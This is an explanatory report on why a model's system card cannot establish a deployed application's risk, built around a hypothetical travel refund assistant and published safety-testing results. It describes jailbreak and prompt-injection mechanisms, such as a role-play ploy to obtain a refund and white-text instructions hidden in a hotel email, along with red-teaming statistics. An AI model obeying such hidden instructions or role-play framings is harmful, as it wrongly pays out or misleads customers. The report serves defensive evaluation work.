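# Testing a deployed AI application continuously, and why the base model's safety card is not enough

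## The model, the application built on it, and the model card

A large language model takes in text and produces text in reply. Most people use one inside a product, such as an airline's help desk, a programming tool or a search page that answers in sentences. Usually one company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, trains the model and sells access to it. A second company writes instructions for the model, connects it to documents and software, adds filters and offers the result to its own customers. The first company tests the model for safety before release and publishes many of the results in a model card. The second company then has to work out how much of that testing covers its product, and how much testing it must do itself, repeatedly, while the product is in use.

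In this report, the base model is the released, safety-trained model on which a company builds a product. In research papers, the term often means a model before any safety training. The application, which developers sometimes call a wrapper, is everything the user interacts with: the model together with its instructions, documents, tools, filters and permissions. A configuration is one exact combination of model version, instructions, data sources, tools, filters and settings. If a developer edits one line of the instructions, the same application has a new configuration.

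Where an application ends depends a little on who is looking. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service, which can be a complete application to an outside auditor but is one component to a developer who integrates it and several to the company that runs it.

### One message through an application

A hypothetical travel company has an assistant on its website that calls a commercial model over the internet. The assistant reads the company's policies and customers' emails, can refund up to 200 euros without asking an employee, and has one filter for inputs and another for outputs. A customer writes that her airline cancelled a flight to Lisbon and asks for a refund of the 140 euros she paid for an extra hotel night.

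Her message first reaches the input filter. A filter, or guardrail, is a separate check that blocks or changes inputs, outputs or actions. This one is a small classifier that looks for abuse and for the wording of known attacks, and it lets her message through. The application's code then assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation: be polite, refund only what the policy allows, never discuss another customer's booking. The next step is retrieval, which means fetching documents and adding them to the input so that the model can answer from them. The code finds the policy clause on cancelled flights and the hotel's confirmation email, adds both, and puts the customer's message at the end.

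Before replying to the customer, the model returns a request to use a tool, in this case a booking lookup. The code runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This time the model requests a refund of 140 euros. The code behind the refund tool checks only that the sum is no more than 200 euros, then pays. It relies on the model's judgment, based on the text in its input, that the policy entitles her to the money. On the third call the model writes a friendly reply, the output filter finds no card numbers or insults in it, and the customer reads it a few seconds after she pressed the button. Code like this, which calls a model several times, splits up its work or lets it act in steps, is called a scaffold.

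Several parties had a hand in those few seconds.

| Part of the travel assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| The customer's message | The customer |
| System prompt, scaffold, input and output filters | The travel company's developers |
| Policy documents | The travel company, often a department with no developers in it |
| Emails | Whoever wrote them: customers, hotels, airlines, strangers |
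| Refund tool and its 200-euro limit | The travel company, with its payment firm |
| Base model, its updates and the provider's own filters | The model provider |
| The servers on which the model runs | The provider or a separate hosting company |

Neumann and Singh divide a customer-service chatbot in much the same way, and observe that each party typically sees and controls only the parts it manages. The provider's staff know how the model behaves on thousands of test prompts, but they don't know about the Lisbon hotel rule. The travel company's developers can read every reply, but they cannot inspect the model's training or the provider's filters.

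Those provider-side filters can redirect a request as well as refuse it, so a product that asks for one model can show its user text from another. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Fable's filters block a high-risk cybersecurity request, Anthropic uses an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer it, and for blocked biology requests it uses Claude Opus 5, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A travel assistant would rarely trigger either filter.

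An application's components also affect one another. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside classifier then predicts a mental-health crisis. With a crisis plan now in its input, the model writes a therapeutic reply. A passing complaint has become a formal report on file, although every component worked roughly as its maker intended.

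### Attacks, and people who attack on purpose

A jailbreak is a user's input crafted to make the system do what its rules forbid. Suppose a customer with a non-refundable ticket asks the travel assistant to help her write a play in which a travel agent who never says no refunds a booking, and she gives that booking her own booking number. If the assistant calls the refund tool, the jailbreak has worked. Some companies use the word more broadly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also applies it to custom software and chains of several models that an attacker sets up to get past the safeguards.

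A prompt injection is an instruction that someone other than the system's user or developer has hidden in content the system reads. For example, a hotel might add a line to its booking confirmation email, in white text on a white background, telling any assistant that handles the email to recommend the hotel's airport shuttle. A customer then forwards the email and asks when check-in opens. The customer is the target, and the injection has worked if the reply recommends the shuttle. Anthropic gives a more harmful example, an email with hidden text that orders an agent to send out all recent internal communications. A customer who hides a refund order in her own email is instead attempting a jailbreak, because the user wrote the instruction.

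Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail, done to find its faults before attackers do. The travel company might ask an employee to spend an afternoon trying to get the assistant to promise a window seat, which it has no power to promise. She records each wording and its result, and a grader, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the attack succeeded. Suppose she makes 50 attempts across 10 scenarios, and three succeed, all within two scenarios. Her attack success rate is then 6 percent by attempt and 20 percent by scenario. Both figures are called attack success rates, so a rate means little unless its author defines the failure and states the number of attempts.

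An adaptive attacker, whether a person or a program, reads each refusal and rewords the next attempt accordingly. Developers fix the weaknesses these attempts expose and keep the wordings that worked in a regression set, which they rerun to check that the fixes still hold. Continuous red-teaming means repeating this process on a schedule and after each relevant change.

### From a page or two to a book

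The first model cards were much smaller documents than today's. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, usually dated 2019, when it was formally published). They wanted people choosing between models to compare them on ethics and fairness as well as the usual performance measures, and they recommended reporting results separately for different groups of people. Their template's nine sections cover, in order, basic facts about the model, its intended uses, factors that may affect its performance, performance measures, test data, training data, numerical results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts that they filled in the template for two publicly available models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

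*A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) says a model card is meant to be a short record of a page or two. It also repeats Mitchell and colleagues' own caution that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) adds that cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. The practice spread despite these concerns. By early 2024, researchers could analyse about 32,000 cards for *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which found that a card has a moderate effect on how often people download a model.

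Model cards for the big commercial models have grown much longer. The maker of a smile detector can describe its intended use in a sentence, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. Part of the growth probably comes from makers adding a chapter for each new thing the model might do. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 runs to 212 pages, according to the technology site VentureBeat. Other makers write less. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compared Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies mention tests without giving the results. In *GPT 5.5*, he wrote that OpenAI's card also gave too little information.

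The long documents are mostly called system cards, though usage varies. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 records a correction from "model card" to "system card" on page 13. It also records that Anthropic lowered a benchmark score by a tenth of a point within a week of release, so even the edition of a card can matter. The word "system" may cover the model maker's own filters and products, but it does not cover those of a product team that builds on the model.

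### What Anthropic tested in Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026 with a model card of more than 190 pages. Newer models have followed, including Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, but the July card is a good example because Anthropic states the conditions of most of its safety tests.

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version, so a developer who calls an alias may not always get the snapshot that the provider tested. Unless it notes otherwise, Anthropic ran the Opus 5 tests on the final snapshot, with safeguards. "Safeguards" here seems to mean safety training, since Anthropic contrasts this version with a "helpful-only" one that has no safeguards, and since many of the results leave out the filters that run in production. One exception is that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body,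 tested hacking skills on earlier snapshots. Anthropic also used an earlier snapshot when it tried to jailbreak the cybersecurity filters, and said it was confident that the results represent the final model. For simulated influence campaigns, it used the helpful-only version to find out what the model could do, whether or not it would agree to.

The other conditions vary from chapter to chapter. In the table, "off" means without the extra filters that Anthropic adds in production.

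| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Instructions and tools | Filters | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas | No system prompt; then the near-final prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site | Off | Single messages, in seven languages |
| Election misuse over many turns | The same two set-ups | Off | 12 scenarios, 10 conversations each |
| Malicious requests to a coding agent | System prompt and standard tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product | Off | 61 prompts, 10 runs each |
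| Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | Direct access to the model, with an automated attacker | On | Up to 400 calls |
| Prompt injections from a red-teaming competition | Coding, computer use and other tools | Off | Results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts |
| Adaptive prompt injections, coding | Coding environments | Off, then on | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
| Adaptive prompt injections, browsing | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can use a browser | Off, then on | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |

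A reader who quotes a single percentage from this card therefore has to state four or five conditions with it. Some rows describe set-ups that no customer can buy. Anthropic notes that Claude Cowork never runs without safeguards, and the filters-off figure is meant to show the model's raw behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 again leaves out the production safeguards when it tests the model as a coding and computer-use agent.

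The graders differ as well. In the browser tests, a program inside each test environment checked whether the injection had taken effect. In the cyberattack tests, an automated check confirmed that the attacker had reached the goal, for example by encrypting a victim's files. These checks are fairly objective, while grading conversations takes more judgment. For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts wrote a persona with aims and tactics, an older Claude model played that person, and a grader applied a rubric specific to each risk area. Because the rubrics differ, Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas. A Claude model graded political even-handedness. In ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, the model under evaluation also judged whether an attack had used the intended weakness. Anthropic discloses this, and a sceptical reader may give the results less weight.

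Three outside firms also attacked the cybersecurity filters. Trajectory Labs completed one task in roughly 100 hours, using prompting that Anthropic does not expect to transfer easily to other tasks. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan also completed none, with 150 attempts per task. A live bug bounty, in which outsiders would try prompt injections on the model for rewards, was still in preparation when the card was published.

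### Reading the card for the travel assistant

If the travel company builds on Claude Opus 5, much of the model card will cover tasks its assistant will never do, such as designing RNA sequences or attacking simulated company networks. Those chapters assess what the model could do for any user, and a travel company could hardly repeat the tests.

The prompt-injection chapter is much more relevant to the travel company. The 28 scenarios behind the competition attacks include private data theft and "unintended financial transactions", which would cover an unwanted refund. Opus 5 did well on these attacks, and Anthropic puts an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts at 2.0 percent without extra filters. The company should prefer that figure to the lower ones that Anthropic measured with its injection detectors running, because Anthropic says it runs the detectors across many of its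 own products, and the company cannot assume that they also cover its assistant.

For the same reason, the results for the bare model are a better starting point than those for claude.ai. The travel company does not get claude.ai's system prompt, which raised the rate of harmless replies to harmful requests from 96.34 to 98.54 percent. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress, as stranded travellers sometimes are.

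A few findings deep in the card matter more for this assistant than the headline scores. In several domains, the failures that Anthropic's experts saw clustered in requests framed as a mock-up, fiction or role-play, which is the approach used by the customer with the play about the generous travel agent. When a user insists on something the model can identify as wrong, as with the customer who says three times that the policy covers her hotel, Opus 5 gives in more often than two of Anthropic's other recent models, though less often than the rest. It also tends to state answers with more confidence than is justified. The harmful-request test covered only Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. If the company sells holidays in German, Italian and Spanish, the card has no harmful-request results for most of its customers.

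Other facts could not appear in any card because they did not exist when Anthropic wrote it or because only the travel company knows them. For example, a 150-euro refund can be correct for one booking and lose the company money on the next, and only its policy documents show which is which. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), which draws on chatbot tests for Singapore's government technology agency, describes a refund chatbot whose owner wants it to decline any conversation about self-harm, for liability reasons. A kind and medically sound answer would count as a failure there, though a general safety classifier may well pass it. What counts as harm also depends on the industry. In another of the paper's examples, an aerospace parts maker may worry much more about wrong technical details than about hateful content, while the operator of a companion chatbot may have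 the opposite worry.

Safety also depends on how the travel company built the application. Anyone who knows the company's email address can send a message that the assistant may later read. The booking lookup may or may not check that the person asking is the person who booked. The input filter may have been trained on attack phrases in English only. The 200-euro limit applies to a single refund, and whether the code would also stop a tenth refund on the same booking depends on one payment routine. The company's developers can test that routine in an afternoon, but Anthropic has never seen it.

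## Why a model's test results do not carry over to a product

The travel company wants to know how likely it is that someone will cause harm through its assistant. This risk, R(m, c, a, h), is the probability that an attacker of type a causes harm h through a product that runs model m in configuration c. Strictly, a configuration includes the model version, but m is separate here because the model is the only thing the card and the product share.

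For the travel assistant, m might be Claude Opus 5, and c consists of the system prompt, the policy documents, the booking lookup, the refund tool with its 200-euro limit and the two filters. The attacker, a, might be a customer with a non-refundable ticket, one free evening and no technical knowledge, or a fraudster running a script all night. The description of the attacker has to include the number of attempts and what the attacker can reach, since a customer who only types in the chat window has fewer options than one who also sends emails that the assistant will read. The harm might be a refund that the policy does not allow, or showing a stranger's itinerary on the screen. One value of R is the chance that the customer gets at least one wrongful refund within 15 attempts.

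R leaves out how severe the harm is. Severity also depends on the setting, and the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that participants in the US National Science Foundation workshop agreed on this even though they defined safety differently. In one of its examples, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling water in the home of a person who needs assistance.

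With this notation, the argument against treating a model card as a test of the product is short:

1. A model card estimates R(m, c, a, h) for one setting of c, a and h, or for a few.
2. The product has a different configuration, different attackers and different harms.
3. R can change greatly when c, a or h changes.
4. Therefore the card does not establish the product's risk.

The travel company cannot report Anthropic's 2.0 percent figure for prompt injections as the risk of its own assistant, or as an upper limit on that risk. The card's figures are still evidence, and the product may turn out safer than the tested set-up.

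### How well the premises hold

The Opus 5 card covers several settings, so "one setting" is a simplification. Other documents leave the setting unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recounts how outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They found no description of whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, memory, tools and guardrails. Model makers have also tested at different points. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) observes that Anthropic mainly showed that its models lacked certain dangerous abilities before any safety measures, while Google stressed how often its models refused after them, so the two sets of results are for different values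 of c.

The travel assistant plainly differs from the setup in which the model was tested. Claude Code differs less, because Anthropic ran some of the Opus 5 tests with that product's own system prompt and standard tools. A company that sells both the model and the product can make the test setup closely match the product, but it still has to guess what attackers will do.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that R can change greatly, which only experiments can support. The evidence is mixed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), for instance, reports that one kind of scaffold clearly lowered scores on two safety benchmarks while another barely changed the overall result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing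 pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. A customer who relies on the developer's tests has more reason than the developer to expect failures that those tests missed.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) went further in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask a meaningful safety question about a model without specifying the context in which people use it.

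The essay's main example is a phishing email, which might tell an employee that a project deadline is urgent and that she should open the attachment. The wording is ordinary, and the malicious part is the attachment, which the attacker has no reason to show to the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails, including a lot of harmless marketing. The other examples are similar. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions concern ordinary synthetic biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. The essay cites research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

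None of these attackers needs a jailbreak, so better resistance to jailbreaks would not stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers use the text, such as the email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses that already catch phishing. They also think it is much easier to spot misuse from an account's whole history, perhaps hundreds of requests, than to judge each request as it arrives. They would keep red-teaming, but as an early warning of what attackers can now do, and would have outsiders do it. A developer has a good reason not to look very hard for powerful attacks, because if it builds one and finds no way to block it, it must either hold back the model or admit that it is knowingly releasing a tool for attackers.

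The essay is mainly about misuse, and it concedes that its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. It also accepts that some outputs, above all child sexual abuse material, are harmful however they are used, and that models should refuse to produce them. It first put non-consensual intimate images in the same group, but dropped the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell who consented. It still argues that refusing all nude images is worthwhile, because this inconveniences users much less than refusing all emails would.

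Two months later, Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the conditions of use. Cullen argues that choosing between them takes skill and care, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help. Cullen also grants that the original essay makes several important points.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Cullen asks where to put a safety measure, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask where anyone can judge whether something is safe. A provider can sensibly train a model to ignore orders hidden in emails, but the safety of a given email assistant can still depend on whether it has permission to send money. The two sides still disagree about how many exceptions there are.

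The phishing example also fits the travel company imperfectly. Someone running a phishing campaign keeps the incriminating context to himself. When a customer asks for a refund she is not owed, the missing context is her booking, payment history and the policy, which are all in the company's databases. Its developers can put those records into the model's input or, better, have the refund code check them.

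Engineers in the tradition of system safety, which studies accidents as failures of whole systems, make a stronger claim. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who holds that claims about the safety of a piece of software are meaningless without the context in which it operates. Yet some findings about a model alone do seem to limit the risk of a product, which would be impossible if her view were strictly right.

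### A model that lacks a dangerous ability

When tests show that a model cannot do something dangerous, researchers call the resulting case for safety an inability argument. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) defines it as the claim that a system lacks the capabilities to cause a catastrophe "in any plausible deployment scenario", and gives the example of a model that cannot build bioweapons because it has no knowledge of them. In the notation above, R is close to zero for that harm at every plausible c and a, so Premise 3 would be false for it and the travel company could rely on the card.

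O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested something very like this example in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents about dual-use biology from the training data. They then measured the gap in the models' knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. The filtered models did no better than chance in a format that hid the alternative answers. Next, the researchers tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text. Despite this large change in configuration, the models remained mostly ignorant of the material through up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood.

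Filtering harmful material out of a model's training data did not stop the model from using such material when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. Retrieval in a product similarly adds relevant text to the prompt. A second defence, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, and it stopped models from using the abstracts. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, every defence they tried failed.

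These results are limited because the questions tested facts rather than the work of making a weapon, and the researchers designed them to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The researchers also note that if a search tool can find the harmful information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model may add little. A product's score on such a test can therefore rise a lot while the harm it makes possible rises only slightly. Even so, a finding that a model has "no knowledge" of a subject is a weaker guarantee once a developer connects the model to a library.

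*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that the design and training data of GPT-2, an early language model, are enough to show that it cannot process audio. This is true of the model, but a developer who puts a transcription program in front of GPT-2 has a product that responds to speech.

### A weak model with a powerful tool

Now suppose the travel company switches to a small, cheap model that fails every hacking test and knows almost no biology. Its safety card would report nothing alarming. The company connects it to a tool that cancels bookings, with no limit and no confirmation step. One mistaken call, or one instruction hidden in an email, could leave a family at the airport without a flight. The model only has to produce a booking number and the name of a tool, which takes no dangerous ability, and a weaker model may well be easier to trick into doing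 so.

For a single attempt at a harm that requires a tool call, the risk splits into two factors:

R = P(the model requests the harmful action) × P(the code carries it out, given the request)

If, for illustration, the model requests a wrongful refund in 5 percent of attempts and the travel company's code rejects nine out of ten of those requests, the company pays out in 0.5 percent of attempts. If the code never checks, the company pays out in 5 percent. The hacking and biology chapters of a model's safety card measure neither the model's request rate nor the code's rejection rate. The prompt-injection chapter measures something close to the request rate, but in configurations the model's maker chose. The rejection rate depends on code that the travel company wrote or bought.

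A tool can also supply an ability the model lacks. A model that cannot find security flaws itself may be able to run a program that finds them. The product can then find flaws even though the maker correctly reported that the model cannot.

### A strong model with almost no outlet

*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a post on a personal blog, describes the opposite case, a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However capable the underlying model is, the system can only classify a photograph. The second factor in the formula is therefore zero for every harmful action, and a reader who applied the card's chapters on cyberattacks to this product would greatly overestimate its danger.

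The travel company could build something similar. The model would read a claim and the policy, and the code would accept only "covered" or "not covered" as output. If an employee then makes the decision, the worst result is bad advice to the employee. If the code instead pays whenever the model outputs "covered", the same two outputs decide whether money is paid. The blog post makes a related point about stakes, which is that misidentifying a bratwurst does not put anyone in hospital.

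A read-only product is less restricted than one that can give only two answers, although developers may treat both as harmless. Taking away the tools that change things prevents only the harms that need those tools. An assistant that can look up bookings and write free text cannot pay anyone, but it can still show one customer another's itinerary, invent a right to a refund, or recommend the airport shuttle because a hotel hid an instruction to do so in its email.

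Risk is therefore limited if the model lacks the ability to cause the harm in any relevant configuration, or if the product's code blocks every route to the harm whatever the model produces. The travel company can usually check the code more easily than the model's abilities, because its developers can read the code.

### When results for the model limit the product's risk

To put an upper bound on the risk of many products at once, a tester needs a number B such that R(m, c, a, h) ≤ B for every configuration c in a set C and every attacker a in a set A. The bound then holds for any product whose configuration and attackers fall inside those sets. Since nobody can test every configuration in C, testers build the strongest one they can and assume that no other gives a higher R.

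*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to cyberattacks. It begins with a risk model, which names an actor, a way of causing harm and a target. In its example, AI helps a person without technical skills to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that such a person, with the AI's help, does not reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators cannot test this on real infrastructure, so they use exercises in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. They set the pass mark by estimating how real people at each skill level would score. They also test more than one set-up, because a skilled attacker may get better results by building an agent than by typing questions into a chat window. They test the easiest harmful scenarios first, reasoning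 that a system that fails at those is unlikely to be of high concern in others.

All this depends on how hard the evaluators try to get the model's best performance. At the most demanding standard, Goemans and colleagues expect them to add tools such as a web browser, build scaffolds, fine-tune the model, and keep going until further effort brings little improvement. The crucial assumption is that no product or attacker will add more tools, data or fine-tuning than the evaluators did. The paper lists ways this assumption can fail. Someone may keep a better technique secret, or a government may fine-tune the model on a private database of software flaws. Evaluators under commercial pressure may also choose tasks that the model happens to do badly on.

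The paper's main remedy for unknown improvements is to set the danger threshold low, so that a model can improve somewhat after testing without becoming dangerous. How much room to leave is unsettled. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed later enhancements among the open questions for inability arguments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25 percent for how it addressed the issue. The developer's framework referred to a "safety buffer", and the assessors wanted to know which enhancements and forecasts it was based on. They also pointed out that reasoning models often improve with more computing power per answer, so a product team can take a model beyond the tested range just by raising a spending limit.

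An ability limit of this kind also differs from a good record of refusals. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, a model's capability sets the outer limit of the help it could give a terrorist, while its guardrails and disposition determine what it shares. In the pilot study that the journal reports, almost a third of responses gave meaningful help despite the guardrails. Testers measure a refusal rate in one configuration, and another may produce a different rate. A well-tested lack of ability should hold across a much wider range of configurations.

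If a card reports that a model failed at designing RNA sequences even with expert tools and fine-tuning, that limit also applies to the travel assistant, because hotel confirmations and a refund tool don't help anyone design RNA. The card's results on hidden instructions and wrongful payments don't carry over, because the emails the assistant reads can contain hidden instructions and its refund tool can make wrongful payments.

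### Faults that arise between components

So far the argument has treated c as a single thing that a developer can swap for another. Neumann and Singh examine the components within it. They use the word "cascade" for the process in which components change the data, or one another's behaviour, between a user's request and the reply. For example, stored preferences bring in the user's history, and formatting rules rearrange the reply. The effects of different components can amplify or cancel one another. Using a borrowed comparison, Neumann and Singh liken separating these effects to taking the tomato out of a blended soup rather than a salad.

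The travel assistant might develop a fault if its developers start running the input filter over retrieved documents as well as customers' messages, and set it to delete any sentence that looks like an order to the model. The hotel policy says that the company pays for extra nights after a cancelled flight, then adds, "Do not refund nights booked through another agency." The filter deletes the second sentence, so the model approves a refund for nights booked through another agency. Both components still pass their own tests, because the filter deleted an order as designed and the model applied the text it received.

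A test of the whole assistant would catch the wrongful refund, if a tester thought to try a night booked elsewhere, but it would not show the cause. Neumann and Singh object to testing only the finished product for this reason, and because such a test can miss components that become active only under certain conditions. In the example, the developers might blame the model and spend a week rewriting the system prompt. With a log of the text at each step, they would find the missing sentence within minutes. The objection is stronger for agents that select their own tools, because the chain of components can differ from one request to the next.

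Neumann and Singh want auditors to complement tests of the model by tracing data as it passes between components and deliberately varying the configuration. Their paper is conceptual, and its examples illustrate how cascades could cause harm without measuring how often they do. They also cite research suggesting that the core behaviour of larger models is harder to change, which may limit how far the surrounding components can reshape a model's responses. If that holds widely, results for large models should carry over to products better than Neumann and Singh's argument alone suggests. Tracing also carries a risk, since a published system prompt can help an attacker write a jailbreak for it.

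### What each level of testing can establish

| What the tester examines | What the results can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities, with strong tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning | A limit on harms that need those abilities, for products that add no more than the testers did | Harms that come from access or permissions |
| The model's behaviour, such as refusals | How often it fails in the tested configuration, and a comparison with other models there | How often it fails with another company's instructions, documents and tools |
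| One component, such as the refund code | Whether that part does its job on given inputs, and sometimes that a harm cannot pass through it | Faults that need two components to occur |
| The whole application | How often the tested attacks cause the defined harm in this configuration | The cause of a failure, and attacks that nobody tried |
| The whole application, with logs and one part changed at a time | Which component or combination produced a failure | Combinations that nobody tried |

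A test of the whole application, like the model card, estimates R at only one setting of c, a and h. That setting is much closer to the product's, but it no longer matches once a developer edits the system prompt or a department uploads a new policy. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts such changes with aircraft software, which its makers freeze after certification. The travel company's developers cannot freeze their assistant this way, because part of its input is email that has not yet arrived. They can at least record the exact configuration, the attacker's access and number of attempts, and the definition of harm with every result, so that later readers can tell whether the result still describes the product.

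## How instructions, retrieved documents, fine-tuning and scaffolds change safety results

A model card is a poor test of a product only if risk changes with the configuration. Researchers have tested this by asking a model the same questions before and after changing only the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the fine-tuning or the scaffold. Safety scores usually change, sometimes improving and sometimes worsening, but in one large scaffold experiment much of the change came from how the test posed its questions.

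### System prompts

A model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one stretch of text, and no separate program enforces the developer's rules. The model learned in training to give those rules weight, and each instruction changes how likely each reply is. A safety instruction can therefore help, but an instruction about something else, such as always offering the customer a next step, can make the model less likely to refuse a request.

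The claude.ai system prompt cut Opus 5's rate of harmful replies to harmful requests from 3.66 to 1.46 percent, a reduction of about 60 percent. Anthropic credits the prompt's safety instructions and saw the improvement in long conversations as well as in single messages. A travel company that adds a line about being careful should expect a smaller benefit, because Anthropic presumably knows better than most of its customers which instructions its model needs.

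Other edits have made models less safe, including small changes to a system prompt or its length in two studies cited by Goh and colleagues (Zheng et al., 2024; Lu et al., 2025).

Edits that have nothing to do with safety can also break a product. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested five versions of a prompt on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It used 30 cases for each of three tasks: extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions. Stricter output instructions improved extraction for both models, but seemingly helpful generic rules sometimes lowered scores for answering from documents. In the worst case, adding the rules to the user's part of the prompt reduced Qwen's passes from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30.

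None of Commey's cases was a harmful request, and the sets are too small to estimate how reliable a live product would be. They are still relevant to a travel assistant, where misquoting a refund rule costs money. Commey also gives a hypothetical example of how such a failure might arise, in which a team rewrites its prompt to stress helpfulness and the model begins to answer confidently when the documents don't contain the answer. The team adds an instruction to decline when the evidence is weak, then reruns all its tests in case the new instruction has broken something else.

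### Retrieved documents

It seems reasonable to expect retrieval to make a product safer, at least if the documents are harmless, because the model then answers from text that somebody has checked. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested this expectation and found it wrong for most of the models they tried. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for answering from retrieved documents.)

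In one study, eleven models each responded to 5,592 harmful questions twice, once with no documents and once with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia and instructions to use only those paragraphs. A standard search program had picked the paragraphs as the most relevant to the question. Nobody tampered with the documents or added a jailbreak to the questions. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, then labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

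Eight of the eleven models gave clearly more unsafe replies with documents than without. Llama-3-8B had refused nearly everything without documents, but adding them raised its share of unsafe replies from 0.3 to 9.2 percent and the number of risk categories in which it gave them from seven to all 16. A third version of the test, which let the models use their own knowledge as well as the documents, gave nearly the same results.

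To see whether Wikipedia had supplied the harmful answers, An and colleagues had two models check every set of five paragraphs, and counted a paragraph as harmful only if both agreed. By that standard, 94.7 percent of the sets were harmless. The table shows the share of unsafe replies for seven of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
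| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents were individually much more dangerous, but they were rare, so 81.8 percent of Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies followed harmless documents. The last column probably overstates the effect of harmful documents, because most of the harmful sets were retrieved for questions about malware, one of the subjects on which Llama-3-8B was already least safe without any documents.

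An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe replies that followed harmless documents. In some, the model put the documents' information to harmful use. For example, it turned a text on how police follow vehicles with GPS trackers into advice on using GPS to escape a pursuit. In others, it added dangerous details it had learned in training, although its instructions said to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly consists of plain questions, does not prepare a model to summarise sources safely, and that a model may treat a topic as acceptable when the prompt includes relevant text. They did not test this explanation. They also found that a single document could change a model's behaviour markedly, and that more documents tended to make it less safe.

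The travel assistant could fail in the first of these ways. Suppose the company's policy folder includes a page that teaches staff to spot forged hotel receipts. The page is harmless and useful, but if a customer asks how to get a false receipt accepted, the assistant may turn the page's warning signs into advice on what to avoid.

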